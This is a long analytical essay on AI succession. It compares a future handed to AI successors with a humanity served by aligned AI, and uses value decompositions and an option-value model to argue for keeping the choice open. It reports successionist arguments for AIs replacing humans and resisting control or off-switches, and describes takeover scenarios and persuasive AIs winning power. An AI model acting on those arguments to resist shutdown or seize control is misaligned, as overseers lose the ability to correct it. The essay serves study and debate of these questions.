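# Comparing AI succession with a humanity that has aligned AI

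## What AI successionists claim, and which humans they compare AI with

AI succession means that AI systems replace humans as the beings who decide the long-term future. Humans might die out or survive with almost no say over events. Successionism is the view that this would be good or right, at least if the successor is good enough. Few people hold this view, even in the AI industry. But Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview with Jasmine Sun, a journalist who reports from inside Silicon Valley's AI circles, writes that a few of the people building AI hope for a world run by machines instead of humans. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a hostile survey of the movement, counts Google co-founder Larry Page among them.

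Successionists claim that AIs would know more than humans, reflect better on moral questions, spread further through space and live better lives. An obvious reply is that humans could also have highly capable AI working for them, so the fair comparison is with those humans rather than present ones. This reply applies only if successionists are comparing AI with humans roughly as they are now. They mostly are, but the texts vary, and one of the best-known proponents is an exception.

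### Who has argued for succession

The idea predates the current AI boom. In a 1989 article that Truthdig quotes, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, "cheerfully concludes" that humanity has less than a hundred years left, and suggests ways to speed up the process. He wrote that machines would soon be able to design and build themselves, and would then no longer need the human society that created them. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a critic's account of why such ideas spread, Jan Kulveit (2025) quotes Moravec calling the machines "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form". These phrases make succession look more like growing old with successful children than like a defeat.

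Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who received the Turing Award in 2025, uses the same picture. In June 2023 he argued at a conference that people may one day find it desirable, even necessary, to grant autonomy to advanced AI agents, as Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* In July he gave a keynote called "AI Succession" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Truthdig quotes him as saying that succession is inevitable, that the machines might "displace us from existence", and that people should not resist. A later essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, reports that he asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the essayist asked if he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA".

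Sutton set out his reasoning in four steps in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He thinks succession follows from these claims, though he allows that it could go well or badly.

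The four steps have no bearing on whether succession would be good. Sutton judges that from "the point of view of the universe". Plants, animals and humans are replicators, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. AIs are designed, so their makers can understand and change them, and AIs can design further AIs. Sutton ranks this shift from replication to design with the appearance of stars, planets and life. Patel accepted the four steps but did not share Sutton's optimism. He said kinship with our successors is not enough reason to welcome them, since a future generation of Nazis would be human too. He added that a Russian who wanted to be rid of the tsar still had reason to ask what would replace him. Sutton conceded that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, which is hard to reconcile with telling people not to resist.

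Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, gave the movement its most durable phrase, "worthy successor", meaning an AI, or a civilisation of AIs, to which it would be right to hand the future. His podcast, The Trajectory, has a series on "posthuman intelligences that deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". One guest was the astrophysicist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society. According to the programme's summary, Rees thinks the true tragedy would be wasting the chance to seed a more diverse and potent future, not losing the human species. Faggella judges worth by what he calls "potentia", which David Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, describes as roughly the spark of life. An AI can fail to meet this standard, so Faggella need not welcome whatever system wins.

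In August 2014 Elon Musk wrote that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, a post with which Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* begins. (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer, loads the operating system and then has nothing left to do.) On 5 October 2026 he posted that propagating superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Émile Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) collects the reactions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI companies, concluded that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to mean that people are building a successor species. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026)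 gave a milder reading, that Musk had recast his old warning but kept his concerns about safety. Musk's tone has clearly changed, since he now describes as a success the role he once hoped humans would not turn out to have. But the post leaves open whether humans would also go to the stars and who would be in charge there, so it is weak evidence that he is a settled successionist.

### The four advantages

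The claim about knowledge starts from software's ability to copy itself. Sutton, talking to Patel, imagines an AI that sends out a copy to "go learn something interesting on the other side of the planet" and then takes back what the copy has learned, which no human scholar can do. He also warns that what comes back might carry viruses or hidden goals and warp the mind that absorbs it.

In a definition that Torres quotes in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Sigal Samuel of Vox describes successionists as believing that AIs "could become our moral superiors". Successionists go on to argue that it is wrong to keep such AIs down, or even to align them with human values. Presumably, they think alignment would hold the better moral judge to the standards of the worse one.

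For the claim about space, people usually cite Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind effective accelerationism, a movement for building advanced AI as fast as possible. "I don't think we're adapted to take to the stars," he said of humans in a podcast interview that Truthdig quotes, and he concluded that some other form of life will go. The same article includes the plainest version of the wellbeing claim, from the philosopher Derek Shiller, who would devote the planet's resources to "artificial creatures with better lives".

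### Which humans are on the other side

All four claims compare AI with humans, nearly always present-day ones. Verdon's is the clearest example, since he is talking about bodies that evolution fitted to one planet. Faggella wrote on Twitter, in a line that Kulveit quotes, "if it's dumb apes forever thats a dumbass ending for earth life". The word "forever" implies that the alternative to a successor is a humanity that never improves.

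A tweet is weak evidence, but the same contrast appears in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, Samuel's May 2026 report on an invitation-only symposium that Faggella organised. In her words, not Faggella's, a worthy successor is an AI "so beyond the mere human" that people would want it to replace humanity. At the symposium Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, protested that AI could be "just a tool for us", and Faggella told him he was a brave man for entering the room. So the option of humans equipped with AI did come up, but as an outsider's position. A more sympathetic reading of Faggella is that he wants to know what sort of process should shape the future, without presuming that the answer is AI. In that case the apes are rhetoric, and his question doesn't depend on them.

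Some successionist arguments use categories that place AI above present-day humans by definition. Shapiro, who used to believe in replacement and still thinks the arguments deserve consideration, retells a scheme from the physicist Max Tegmark. Life 1.0, such as trees and insects, changes more or less only through evolution. Life 2.0, mostly humans, can also learn and pass on what it learns. Life 3.0, the machine, can redesign its hardware as well. The scheme sorts beings by what they can do, so people or their descendants would also count as Life 3.0 if they could redesign their own bodies and brains.

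People can make this assumption without disdain for humans. One reader who replied to Kulveit's essay argued from the risk of extinction. If dangerous technologies are easy enough to find, people will find them with or without powerful AI, and a powerful AI would be better than humans at protecting at least itself. On this view, the choice is between a future in which AI survives, with luck alongside humans, and one in which humanity tries to last "unaided" and probably fails. This is a serious argument for building powerful AI, but it does little to settle who should be in charge afterwards, because an aligned AI could protect humans from the same dangers.

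The AI researcher Nina Panickssery opposes succession but accepts the premise that AIs would spread faster than humans and create more value. She prefers her own kind, much as people prefer their own families, and would not have her relatives killed or sterilised to make way for smarter, kinder and happier people. In the future she wants, human descendants spread over the planets more slowly than AIs would, and with less total value by an impartial count. She accepts improvement if it is very gradual and each generation endorses the next, but she is unsure about editing herself gene by gene into a remote descendant. She does not consider that advanced AI could work for human descendants and speed up their spread as well. She may therefore be conceding two of the four advantages, space and wellbeing, unnecessarily.

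Sutton does not fit the pattern. He concluded to Patel that succession would be "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans", and his four-step argument does not imply one over the other. If power goes to the most intelligent beings, those could be augmented humans. But when Sutton explains why he is open to change, he says that humanity "has not had a super good track record", which is the record of people without advanced AI. Moravec is hard to place for a different reason. If the machines are "ourselves in more potent form", it is unclear whether he is comparing them with humans at all.

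Kulveit replies to successionists that individual humans could become much smarter and wiser, and that humanity as a collective is even further from its limits. Shapiro, another critic, asks why people would not use superintelligence to "perfect the human form", and why anyone should think this less likely than leaving humanity behind.

### Aligned AI, counterfactuals and the total view

Aligned AI tries to do what the people it serves want, including what they would want after thinking it through. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) attributes a similar idea to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who sees the difficulty as getting highly capable systems to act reliably on human intentions and interests. An aligned AI that serves a cruel ruler will help with the cruelty. Unaligned AI has aims that differ from those of the people its makers built it to serve.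 It could be kinder than its makers, and a worthy successor might well be unaligned in this sense.

The counterfactual to AI succession is what would happen without it, and there are at least two candidates. One is unaided humanity, a future in which humans have roughly today's abilities and no highly capable AI. Another is AI-empowered humanity, a future in which humans, or people descended from or continuous with them, set the aims and aligned AI does much of the work. Which is the right counterfactual depends partly on the facts. It would be unaided humanity if governments permanently banned advanced AI, and AI-empowered humanity if developers knew how to align their systems but proposed to give them power over humanity anyway.

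Much of the successionist case also leans on the total view in population ethics, by which a future is better the more wellbeing it contains in sum. If n individuals have lifetime wellbeing w₁ to wₙ, the value of the future is

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.

Ten billion people with 80 units each make 800 billion units. A trillion people with 8 units each make 8 trillion, so on the total view the second future is ten times as good, although each life in it is a tenth as good. The number of lives counts as much as their quality, which is why expansion into space matters so much to the argument. What the individuals are made of doesn't count, so a digital mind (one that runs on a computer, whether an AI or a copy of a human mind) adds to the total if it has experiences that go well for it. Someone who rejects the total view can accept Panickssery's concession about total value without giving up much.

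### What an AI-empowered humanity could look like

The mildest form is people with AI tools, which is what Carson was asking for. A scientist picks the question, an AI does the calculations or proposes the experiment, and the scientist judges the result. Shapiro points out that people have been building machines that outdo them for generations, such as microscopes, telescopes and hydraulic presses, and nobody thought telescopes should replace astronomers. Similarly, a parliament or a court could keep its human members and give them AI advisers that test policies, catch errors and report what millions of citizens want. If Kulveit is right that humanity has more room to improve collectively than individually, most of the gain may come from improving institutions in this way.

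People could also delegate whole projects to AI agents that act for long periods with little supervision. Chin and colleagues define being in control as setting goals that one could plausibly reach and then reaching them reliably, and they argue that humanity can be in control even where it does not directly control the AI systems. Power over things is not enough for being in control, since a farmer who cannot cook stays hungry after a great harvest. They require that people be able to reset their goals as well as set them. The system that acts for people must be able to sense what is going on, decide and intervene, with enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and the goals of its parts must fit the higher goals. The ability to reset goals separates delegation from a handover, in which humans deliberately give AI lasting control over the direction of their civilisation.

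The most radical form changes the people themselves. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that rapid medical progress might make it possible to raise human intelligence or radically modify human biology. He also mentions uploads, "digital human minds instantiated in software", which he warns carry risks. Torres, who quotes him, does not accept that this is a human future. Torres grants that transformed humans differ from AIs that engineers build from scratch, and likens those AIs to an invasive species released on an island. But Torres argues that in either case ordinary people would be useless and in the way, and would soon disappear.

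That objection doesn't apply to tools, advisers or most delegation, since people who use them keep their present bodies and minds. But it affects how well an AI-empowered humanity can answer the successionists. If uploads count as people, humans could travel between the stars as software, just as AIs could. Otherwise, Verdon's remark about human bodies still has some force.

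## Giving both futures the same technology

The argument for comparing succession with an AI-empowered humanity runs as follows:

1. A world able to build a successor has highly capable AI.
2. If people there can align that AI, they can have its abilities at their service.
3. In that case, whatever AIs could achieve through their abilities as rulers, they could also achieve on behalf of humans.
4. So abilities alone cannot favour succession.
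5. What remains is the difference in who sets the aims.

Giving both futures the same technology removes one kind of reason for replacing humans. Suppose an AI successor would cure every disease within a decade. If aligned AI would do the same for a human health service, the cures are a reason to build the AI but not to give it power. This doesn't show that humans should stay in charge, since AIs might set better aims.

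### Who makes the argument

A version of the argument appeared on Faggella's own podcast, The Trajectory, in November 2025, when he interviewed the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith was then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy but was speaking for himself. The episode's title calls a wiser, AI-powered civilisation the "successor". According to the programme's summary of the episode, *Joe Carlsmith* (2025), he means a civilisation that grows wiser, not a single entity. AI would be a set of tools that might help people think more clearly, do better philosophy and stay truer to what is good.

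The wording is the programme's, so it may be tidier than what Carlsmith would write himself. Still, it reverses Faggella's phrase. Faggella contrasts a worthy successor with an "eternal hominid kingdom", in which humans rule forever and presumably stay much as they are. A civilisation that uses AI to become wiser fits neither label. It replaces present-day humanity as an educated adult replaces a child, without anyone having to hand power to AIs.

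*AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, applies the same reasoning to a narrower proposal. In 2024 the philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça suggested preparing artificial successors as insurance in case a pandemic or runaway climate change wiped out humanity. One worry was that a rogue superintelligence might interfere, and they answered that the successors might be ready in time and able to fight it off. The commentary replies that this would take a friendly AI strong enough to stop the rogue one, and that such an AI could be expected to save the humans too. The reply is good when the threat is AI but weaker if a plague has already killed everyone, and the commentary accepts that planning for the worst case is reasonable.

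### What it means to have AI's abilities

The first premise is hard to dispute, but "has" is imprecise, because a world can contain highly capable AI that nobody there controls. This is why the second premise begins with "if".

*What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, by Carlsmith, makes the second premise more exact by defining two separate goals. Safety means avoiding a scenario in which AIs seize power that nobody meant them to have and end up dominating the planet. Benefits means having access to the main good things that superintelligent AI could do. Access doesn't require use, so a society that could cure cancer with its AI but doesn't bother still has Benefits, and so does a totalitarian regime that uses its AI mainly for bad ends. The third step of the argument is therefore about what an AI-empowered humanity could do, whether or not it would.

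Carlsmith's Safety goal doesn't rule out succession either, because he doesn't count a voluntary transfer of power as a loss of control. A society could meet both goals and then choose a handover. Access also doesn't strictly depend on aligning superintelligent agents. He lists other routes, including AIs that aren't agents, AIs with a narrow range of skills, and detailed computer copies of human brains, which he counts as humans. These might be slower or more expensive.

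The third step could fail even if alignment succeeds. *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, answers its title question with imaginary memoirs by the humans. In the first, they build bridges for the ant colonies and spear anteaters but never study disease, and the colonies collapse when an epidemic comes. In a later one, they understand the fungus responsible but may take only actions that an ant could recognise, so they can lead an infected ant away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal.

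The last memoir drops that restriction. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what ants would want if they understood what humans do, and decides that some of them should travel at close to the speed of light. It is unclear whether ants could want or not want this. Conitzer argues that if the Council chose to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting more on its own view of what is good for them than on their desires.

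This is a difficulty for the argument because people go without some of the AIs' abilities if AIs may do only what people can understand, and have less control over the aims if AIs may do more. The wider the gap in intelligence between humans and AIs, the harder it is to give both futures the same abilities and still have humans in charge of one of them. It is uncertain how wide the gap would be. Conitzer allows that people could still give useful input if AI were only somewhat beyond the best human experts, but he doubts that progress would stop there.

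He also assumes that people don't enhance their own minds. An AI-empowered humanity could narrow the gap by enhancing them. But the more it relied on enhancement, the more it would invite Torres's objection that the people who benefited were no longer human.

### Splitting the gain in two

Let V be the value of a future, by whatever standard one applies to all of them. Let S stand for succession, E for AI-empowered humanity and U for unaided humanity. Then

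V(S) − V(U) = [V(S) − V(E)] + [V(E) − V(U)].

The first bracket is the succession gain, the part of the advantage over unaided humanity that comes from AIs being in charge instead of humans. The second is the technology gain, the part that comes from having advanced AI, whoever is in charge. The equation is true for any value of V(E), because V(E) cancels out.

The only way to get from U to S one change at a time is to add advanced AI and then change who rules, because AI can't rule without that technology. When two causes can be changed in either order, the share of the difference attributed to each often depends on which is changed first. Here only one order is possible, so the shares don't depend on a choice of order.

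Suppose U is worth 10 and S is worth 100. Someone who compares only these two sees a gain of 90 from succession. If E is worth 95, the technology gain is 95 − 10 = 85 and the succession gain is 100 − 95 = 5, so succession accounts for about an eighteenth of the apparent gain. If E is worth 110 instead, the technology gain is 100 and the succession gain is −10. Choosing succession over E then makes the future worse, even though succession is still 90 better than unaided humanity.

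A succession gain of five units could still be worth having. On the total view, if each unit stands for a trillion good lives, the gain is five trillion good lives. But a gain this small is sensitive to errors in E. If the true value of E is 101 rather than 95, the gain becomes a loss, even with S and U unchanged.

Many arguments for advanced AI concern only the second bracket. Microsoft AI says it is working towards "humanist superintelligence" and promises better healthcare, more widely shared wealth and new sources of energy. Without AI, it says, "the gains over the next decades look much harder to come by". Successionists and their opponents can both accept all of this, so it doesn't help to choose between their views.

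*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) accepts this accounting and puts nearly all the value in the first bracket. Its author, a pseudonymous utilitarian blogger, wants a handover only after people have strong evidence that the AIs are aligned, and after a period in which humans make the big decisions in consultation with them. An AI-empowered humanity would therefore come first, and the question is whether it should then hand over to the AIs.

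Bentham's Bulldog would go on, and guesses how much is at stake. In the best future, the right values shape everything. A future shaped by a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of that value, and an unguided future, which continues much like the present, would have less than a tenth of the compromise's value. A handover "done correctly" would probably lead to the best future if there are objective moral truths, and to the compromise if there are not. Without a handover, Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the future would be unguided. If there are moral truths and the best future is worth 100, then S is 100 and E is below 1, so the gain from succession is more than 99.

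These guesses repeat the original mistake in a subtler form, because they compare a handover that goes right with a human future that goes as human affairs usually do. Bentham's Bulldog makes the same mistake in asking whether one would prefer decisions by a wise superintelligent AI or by "a random president" with such an AI as adviser. The reason for choosing a president is that people often ignore good moral advice. If they do, the likely value of E is lower than its best-case value. But then the comparison should also use the likely value of S, which includes the chance that the handover goes wrong.

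Opponents of succession can make the reverse mistake. If they define AI-empowered humanity as a future in which AI brings about everything people would ideally want, E is better by definition. V(E) has to be based on what the people who direct aligned AI would do with it, and some of them might be stupid or cruel.

Bentham's Bulldog also likens human oversight of AI to letting a rank amateur veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion. This is right about means, since both want to win and Carlsen knows how. An amateur who had hired Carlsen would be foolish to overrule his moves, but could still decide which tournament to enter, or whether to spend the money on something other than chess. So the analogy supports delegating a great deal to AI, which an AI-empowered humanity can do. To choose the aims too, AIs would need better moral judgement as well as greater skill.

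### Who is choosing, and when

The value of E is relevant to a decision only if the people deciding can bring E about or at least keep it possible, and not everyone can.

| Who is choosing | What they choose between | Is E a live option? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer deciding what to build | AI that serves people, or AI that will rule them | Yes, if the developer can align the AI and rivals don't get there first |
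| A government deciding whether to pause | Waiting, or letting development continue | Yes, but a pause delays it and a permanent ban removes it |
| People facing an unaligned AI that already exists | Resisting, bargaining or giving in | Usually no, unless they can regain control |

For a developer that knows how to align its systems, the technology gain is the same either way, so only the succession gain is left to weigh. A developer that doesn't know how to align them can't choose E simply by intending it. Microsoft AI says it aims for an AI-empowered future, but also asks how anyone is to contain such a system, let alone align it. If a rival is about to release an unaligned AI, a developer that refuses to build a successor may get the rival's AI instead of E.

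A government considering a pause has to count the technology gain in full, because its citizens live in something like U while the pause lasts. Aguirre (2023) considers a similar decision in *Keep the Future Human*, where he asks how far humanity should take AI as it comes to match and exceed human abilities. The diseases that AI might cure are a fair argument against a long pause, though not for succession. The danger of ending up with neither future is an argument for pausing. Carlsmith uses "costly non-failure" for an outcome in which people stay safe but go without the main benefits of superintelligence, and he would accept that outcome if necessary.

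People who face an unaligned AI that has already taken control have mostly lost the option of E. The alternative to its rule may be unaided humanity, if they can shut it down and are afraid to build another, or extinction. So the comparison successionists usually make could be the correct one here. Even having aligned AI may not be enough. Carlsmith notes that someone could solve the alignment problem, in his sense, too late to stop a rogue AI, or with too little power compared with less cautious rivals.

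But these people also have little choice about which successor they get. They face the AI that won, which may be nothing like the worthy successor Faggella has in mind. They might have good reason to come to terms with it, but that would not have been a good reason to build it.

The same people can pass from one row of the table to another. In *Joe Carlsmith — Preventing an AI takeover*, an earlier conversation that Patel published, Carlsmith places takeovers on a spectrum according to how much power people had already handed over. At one end, a single project builds a superintelligence and loses control of it before AI has spread much through the economy. At the other, people have voluntarily automated the police, the courts and large parts of the rest of civilisation, and can no longer follow what is going on. In the first case, E may disappear in a single step. In the second, people have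 many chances to stop, and at each one it makes sense to ask what they would gain by handing over more power.

People who claim that succession is inevitable assume that everyone is already in the last row. If Sutton were right that it is inevitable, the value of E would not matter, but his own conclusion allows for the successors to be AI-enabled, augmented humans.

### Goods that a servant cannot deliver

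An aligned AI can give people a vaccine or a proof, but not its own understanding of the proof or whatever pleasure it takes in it. Some goods may exist only in the mind that has them. If AIs could have deeper understanding, closer friendships or greater joy than any human, people who employed them would get the products but miss those goods. The third step of the argument would then fail, because what the AIs were like would matter, rather than what they could do.

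An AI-empowered humanity can contain such minds too, so the argument is about who sets the aims, not who exists. Humans could alter their own minds to have some of these goods. They could also create digital minds and let them live well without governing anyone, since the happiness of those minds would count whether or not they held power.

However, Bentham's Bulldog points out that digital minds could be so numerous that, with ordinary political rights, they would eventually make nearly all the decisions. An AI-empowered humanity that created them in vast numbers would have to either deny them an equal vote, which seems unjust, or give them one, which would amount to succession by election. It could avoid the choice by creating fewer of them, but then it would lose many of the goods it was trying to include. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that humans might keep control of the solar system while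 AIs decide what happens elsewhere. That would protect human self-government locally, but it would still be mostly succession if we judge by who decides the long-term future.

The AIs that serve humanity may also have interests. Carlsmith thinks they might well be moral patients, beings whose welfare matters for their own sake, and says that, if so, the techniques for controlling them raise "disturbing ethical concerns". Any harm to them would have to be subtracted from the value of E.

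All of this assumes that the successors have experiences. Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow for successors that have none. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* doubts that the existence of such successors would be worth much, and asks how many people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even one with encyclopaedic knowledge or extraordinary skill at the piano. It describes a world of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, that advance science and the arts with nobody conscious to notice. If successors were like this, the goods that exist only in a mind would count in favour of E, because the humans in E would still have them.

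### Valuing AI rule for itself

Some successionists may not care much about abilities. The title of Rees's interview, The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*, gives his view as "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Whether AIs meet that condition doesn't depend on how much AI is available to humans. Sutton's comparison of AIs with children is similar, because a parent doesn't love a child for its productivity and wouldn't give the child up for a tool that did the same work. In the essay that Slashdot excerpts, he complains that people simply assume they want to be able to control AIs.

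Giving both futures the same technology does not refute such a view, but it does separate it from the other arguments for succession. Suppose S and E would each be worth 95 if judged only on knowledge, moral judgement, expansion and wellbeing. A successionist who thinks AI rule is good in itself might add 5 to S, which makes the gain from succession 5. Someone who thinks human self-government is good in itself might then add 15 to E, which changes the gain to −10. Panickssery's preference for her own kind would justify such an addition to E. Neither side can defend its number by pointing to what AIs can do, so a successionist who argues this way has to stop using the four advantages as evidence.

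The remaining claim is moral, and the usual arguments for it seem to support something weaker. Grown children are entitled to run their own lives, but not their parents' lives. If AIs are like children, it might be wrong to own them or to keep a switch that turns them off, but it wouldn't follow that they should decide the future for everyone. If consciousness gives a being some claim to a say, humans have that claim as well as AIs, and the natural result would be to share power. To conclude that humans should step aside instead, a successionist would have to argue that AIs have more at stake or would decide better, and both are claims about how the two futures would go.

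## Keeping the choice of a successor open

Someone could believe that AIs would decide better than humans and still want humans to stay in charge for now. If an AI-empowered humanity became convinced of the case for succession, it could hand over power then, but AIs that already ruled would probably not hand it back. This is an argument from option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. Economists use the idea for decisions such as whether to flood a valley for a dam, since a government that waits can still build next year but can't get the valley back once it has built. Even people who don't mind risk have a reason to wait if waiting loses little and they may learn something that would change the decision.

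AI succession would be hard to undo. If humans died out, nobody would be left to reclaim power, and if they survived, they would face more capable rulers who controlled the armies and factories. Human rule could also become permanent. For example, a dictator with a loyal AI police force might cause lock-in, where a set of values or rulers can no longer be changed. Keeping humans in charge therefore keeps the choice of a successor open only if they avoid this kind of lock-in.

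### Christiano's case for aligned AI first

Paul Christiano, who once led the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, made this argument in a 2018 essay on when unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He saw two ways it could be good for AIs to spread through the universe and achieve their goals. They might want what humans want, or they might flourish on their own terms in a way humans should be glad about. He guessed that the second could recover about 25% of the expected value lost by building unaligned AI, and added that more thought might move the figure to zero or above 90%.

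Christiano counts an AI as a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and aligned AI is worth 100, the gamble is worth 90. A successor worth 95 therefore qualifies, although it is worth less than aligned AI. So being a good successor in this sense is a reason to prefer an AI to a serious risk of extinction, but not to an aligned AI that people already know how to build.

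Christiano thinks that people should strongly prefer aligned AI, even if they knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor, because of its option value. He sees no sign that people will have worked out what kind of world they want by the time they build advanced AI, and aligned AI would let them keep thinking about it. They might well conclude that the universe should be full of AIs with good lives. He says both sides can want that, but they disagree about whether to hand over control to whatever AIs engineers can build today.

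One reader objected that an AI fit to be given the universe must share many human values, and so must be aligned. But Christiano, too, defines an aligned AI as one that tries to do what its operator wants, even if it mistakenly buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. An AI that merely happens to share the operator's tastes is unaligned. This definition suits the argument, because only an AI that was trying to serve the operator would change course if the operator had second thoughts.

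Sutton and Moravec both compare AIs with children, which can make this caution look mean. Christiano replies that people also create corporations. He finds it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and doing its equivalent of maximising profit as to imagine, as optimists do, automated children spreading through it and making some strange AI equivalent of art. He allows that the PepsiCo future might turn out to be morally valuable, but thinks this is hardly obvious. He calls both analogies inaccurate, but the corporation is still a good counterexample to the idea that whatever humans create deserves to inherit from them.

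An AI can deserve decent treatment without being entitled to control the universe. Christiano worries that compassion will lead people to confuse the two, especially once developers can train AIs to seem sympathetic. He imagines an AI that has the aims of a company like PepsiCo but is better than humans at seeming human, so that anyone who warns against it looks like a moral monster.

He doesn't think every unaligned AI would be a bad successor, though. His main example, which he admits is "completely insane", is a simulated Earth that people run and rerun until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than their own. They then show it the real world and give it control. If every civilisation did this, they would in effect swap worlds, which seems better than each accepting a 10% risk of extinction. Selfish civilisations could exploit this by taking a new world and keeping the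 old one, so the people running the simulation would first test whether the simulated civilisation would make the same offer to others, and let it out only if it would.

The example is a decent argument that some non-human minds would be worth trusting, largely because those minds arose through evolution and social life like ours. Present AI systems arose differently. In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano said he would not hand the world to a system "shaped by web text and what was good for making money", even if he wanted machines to have it eventually.

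In that interview he said that engineers may build advanced AI within years, while people would naturally take generations to decide what should replace humanity. He doesn't want finishing the technology to force that decision. He thinks people should not build an AI if the only way to cope with it is to be ready to hand it the world, and that a company such as Anthropic should not make the decision for everyone. He told Patel that even a hundred years would probably be too short to decide, and that most of the goodness of humans, in this comparison, comes from option value. He likes people now more than those of 500 years ago, and wants the gradual improvement to continue.

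### What waiting is worth

A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Measure everything against an AI-empowered humanity that stays in charge for good, so that this future counts as 0. Suppose a proposed successor would be better than that with probability b, by an amount G, and otherwise worse by an amount L. Succession now is then worth

bG − (1 − b)L.

If people wait, they may hand over later. Let r be the chance that they do so when they should, and f the chance that they do so when they should not. Let d be the share of the gain that the delay destroys. Waiting is then worth

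b·r·(1 − d)·G − (1 − b)·f·L.

If b = 0.5 and G = L = 100, succession now is worth 50 − 50 = 0. Suppose that people who wait have a 60% chance of handing over if the successor is good (r = 0.6) and a 10% chance if it is bad (f = 0.1), and that delay causes no loss (d = 0). Waiting is then worth 30 − 5 = 25.

If humans would never hand over power, whatever they learned, then r = f = 0 and waiting is worth 0, because an option they will never use has no value. Succession now is also worth 0 if b = 0.5, but it is worth 20 if b = 0.6. So a successionist who is sure that humans will keep power regardless of the evidence has no reason to be reassured by a promise to keep the question open.

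Willingness to hand over isn't enough either. If r and f are equal and delay does no harm, waiting is worth r times the value of succession now, because people would be choosing no better than at random. The benefit of waiting comes entirely from telling good successors from bad ones, and Christiano's worry about sympathetic AIs is that people may fail to do this. If clever persuasion raised f from 0.1 to 0.6 in the example, the value of waiting would fall from 25 to 0.

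Waiting beats succession now when

(1 − b)(1 − f)L > b[1 − r(1 − d)]G.

The left side is the loss people expect to avoid by rejecting bad successors, and the right side is the gain they expect to miss by rejecting or delaying good ones. With the same r, f and d, and with G equal to L, waiting is better when b is below about 0.69. So in this example, Christiano's preference for aligned AI over a probably good successor holds if "probably" means 60% but fails if it means 80%, because succession now is then worth 60 and waiting is worth 46.

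He could answer that L is much bigger than G. If an AI-empowered humanity would already achieve most of what is possible, a successor could add little and lose a lot. With G = 10 and L = 90, succession now is worth 8 − 18 = −10 even with an 80% chance of a good successor, while waiting is worth about 3.

By contrast, Bentham's Bulldog's guesses weaken the case for waiting. They make G about 99 and L only about 1, unless a bad successor would do worse than leave the universe empty, for example by creating vast suffering. On those numbers, waiting beats succession now only if b is below about 2%. Bentham's Bulldog's demand for strong evidence before any handover still makes sense if people who waited for the evidence would almost certainly act on it (r close to 1), or if a bad successor could be much worse than an empty universe.

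The formula also assumes that a bad successor stays bad. AIs in power might reflect, notice their mistake and put it right, perhaps by creating better successors of their own. If they had a chance h of doing so in time to avoid the whole loss, succession now would be worth

bG − (1 − b)(1 − h)L.

In the first example this comes to 50h, so succession now would match waiting if h were 0.5. This is a point in favour of successors built to keep questioning their own values. But a successor is most likely to be bad because it has bad aims, and it would need good aims to want to correct itself. A civilisation of profit-maximisers might become much better at making profits without ever questioning whether profit should be its goal.

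Delay matters less than one might expect, at least with these numbers. In the first example, waiting is better than succession now as long as d is below five-sixths. The actual size of d depends mainly on what is lost by settling space later.

Waiting may also harm AIs that are made to work against their will. Patel asked Christiano whether anyone should want "gods who are enslaved forever". Christiano replied that if AIs turn out to be more like people than tools, the best plan is to stop building them until humans understand what they are doing. He thinks the worst position is to admit that AIs may be persons and still make vast numbers of them for profit. In the first example, a harm of 25 to unwilling AI workers would cancel the benefit of waiting.

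### Whether human values deserve the benefit of the doubt

One assumption of the model is that humans should be the ones who wait and decide. Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) tests that assumption by asking how valuable alignment is on several moral views. Barnett finds it clearly valuable for anyone who cares about people alive today or about the survival of the human species. On the total view, he finds its value unclear and plausibly close to neutral, for reasons involving AI consciousness and how humans would use their resources.

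A commenter replied that people who hold the total view should generally support alignment work anyway, and perhaps a pause or slowdown, because these measures preserve option value. If AIs turn out to matter morally, and it would be good for them to fill the universe and pursue aims that don't look particularly human, people can still in principle let them.

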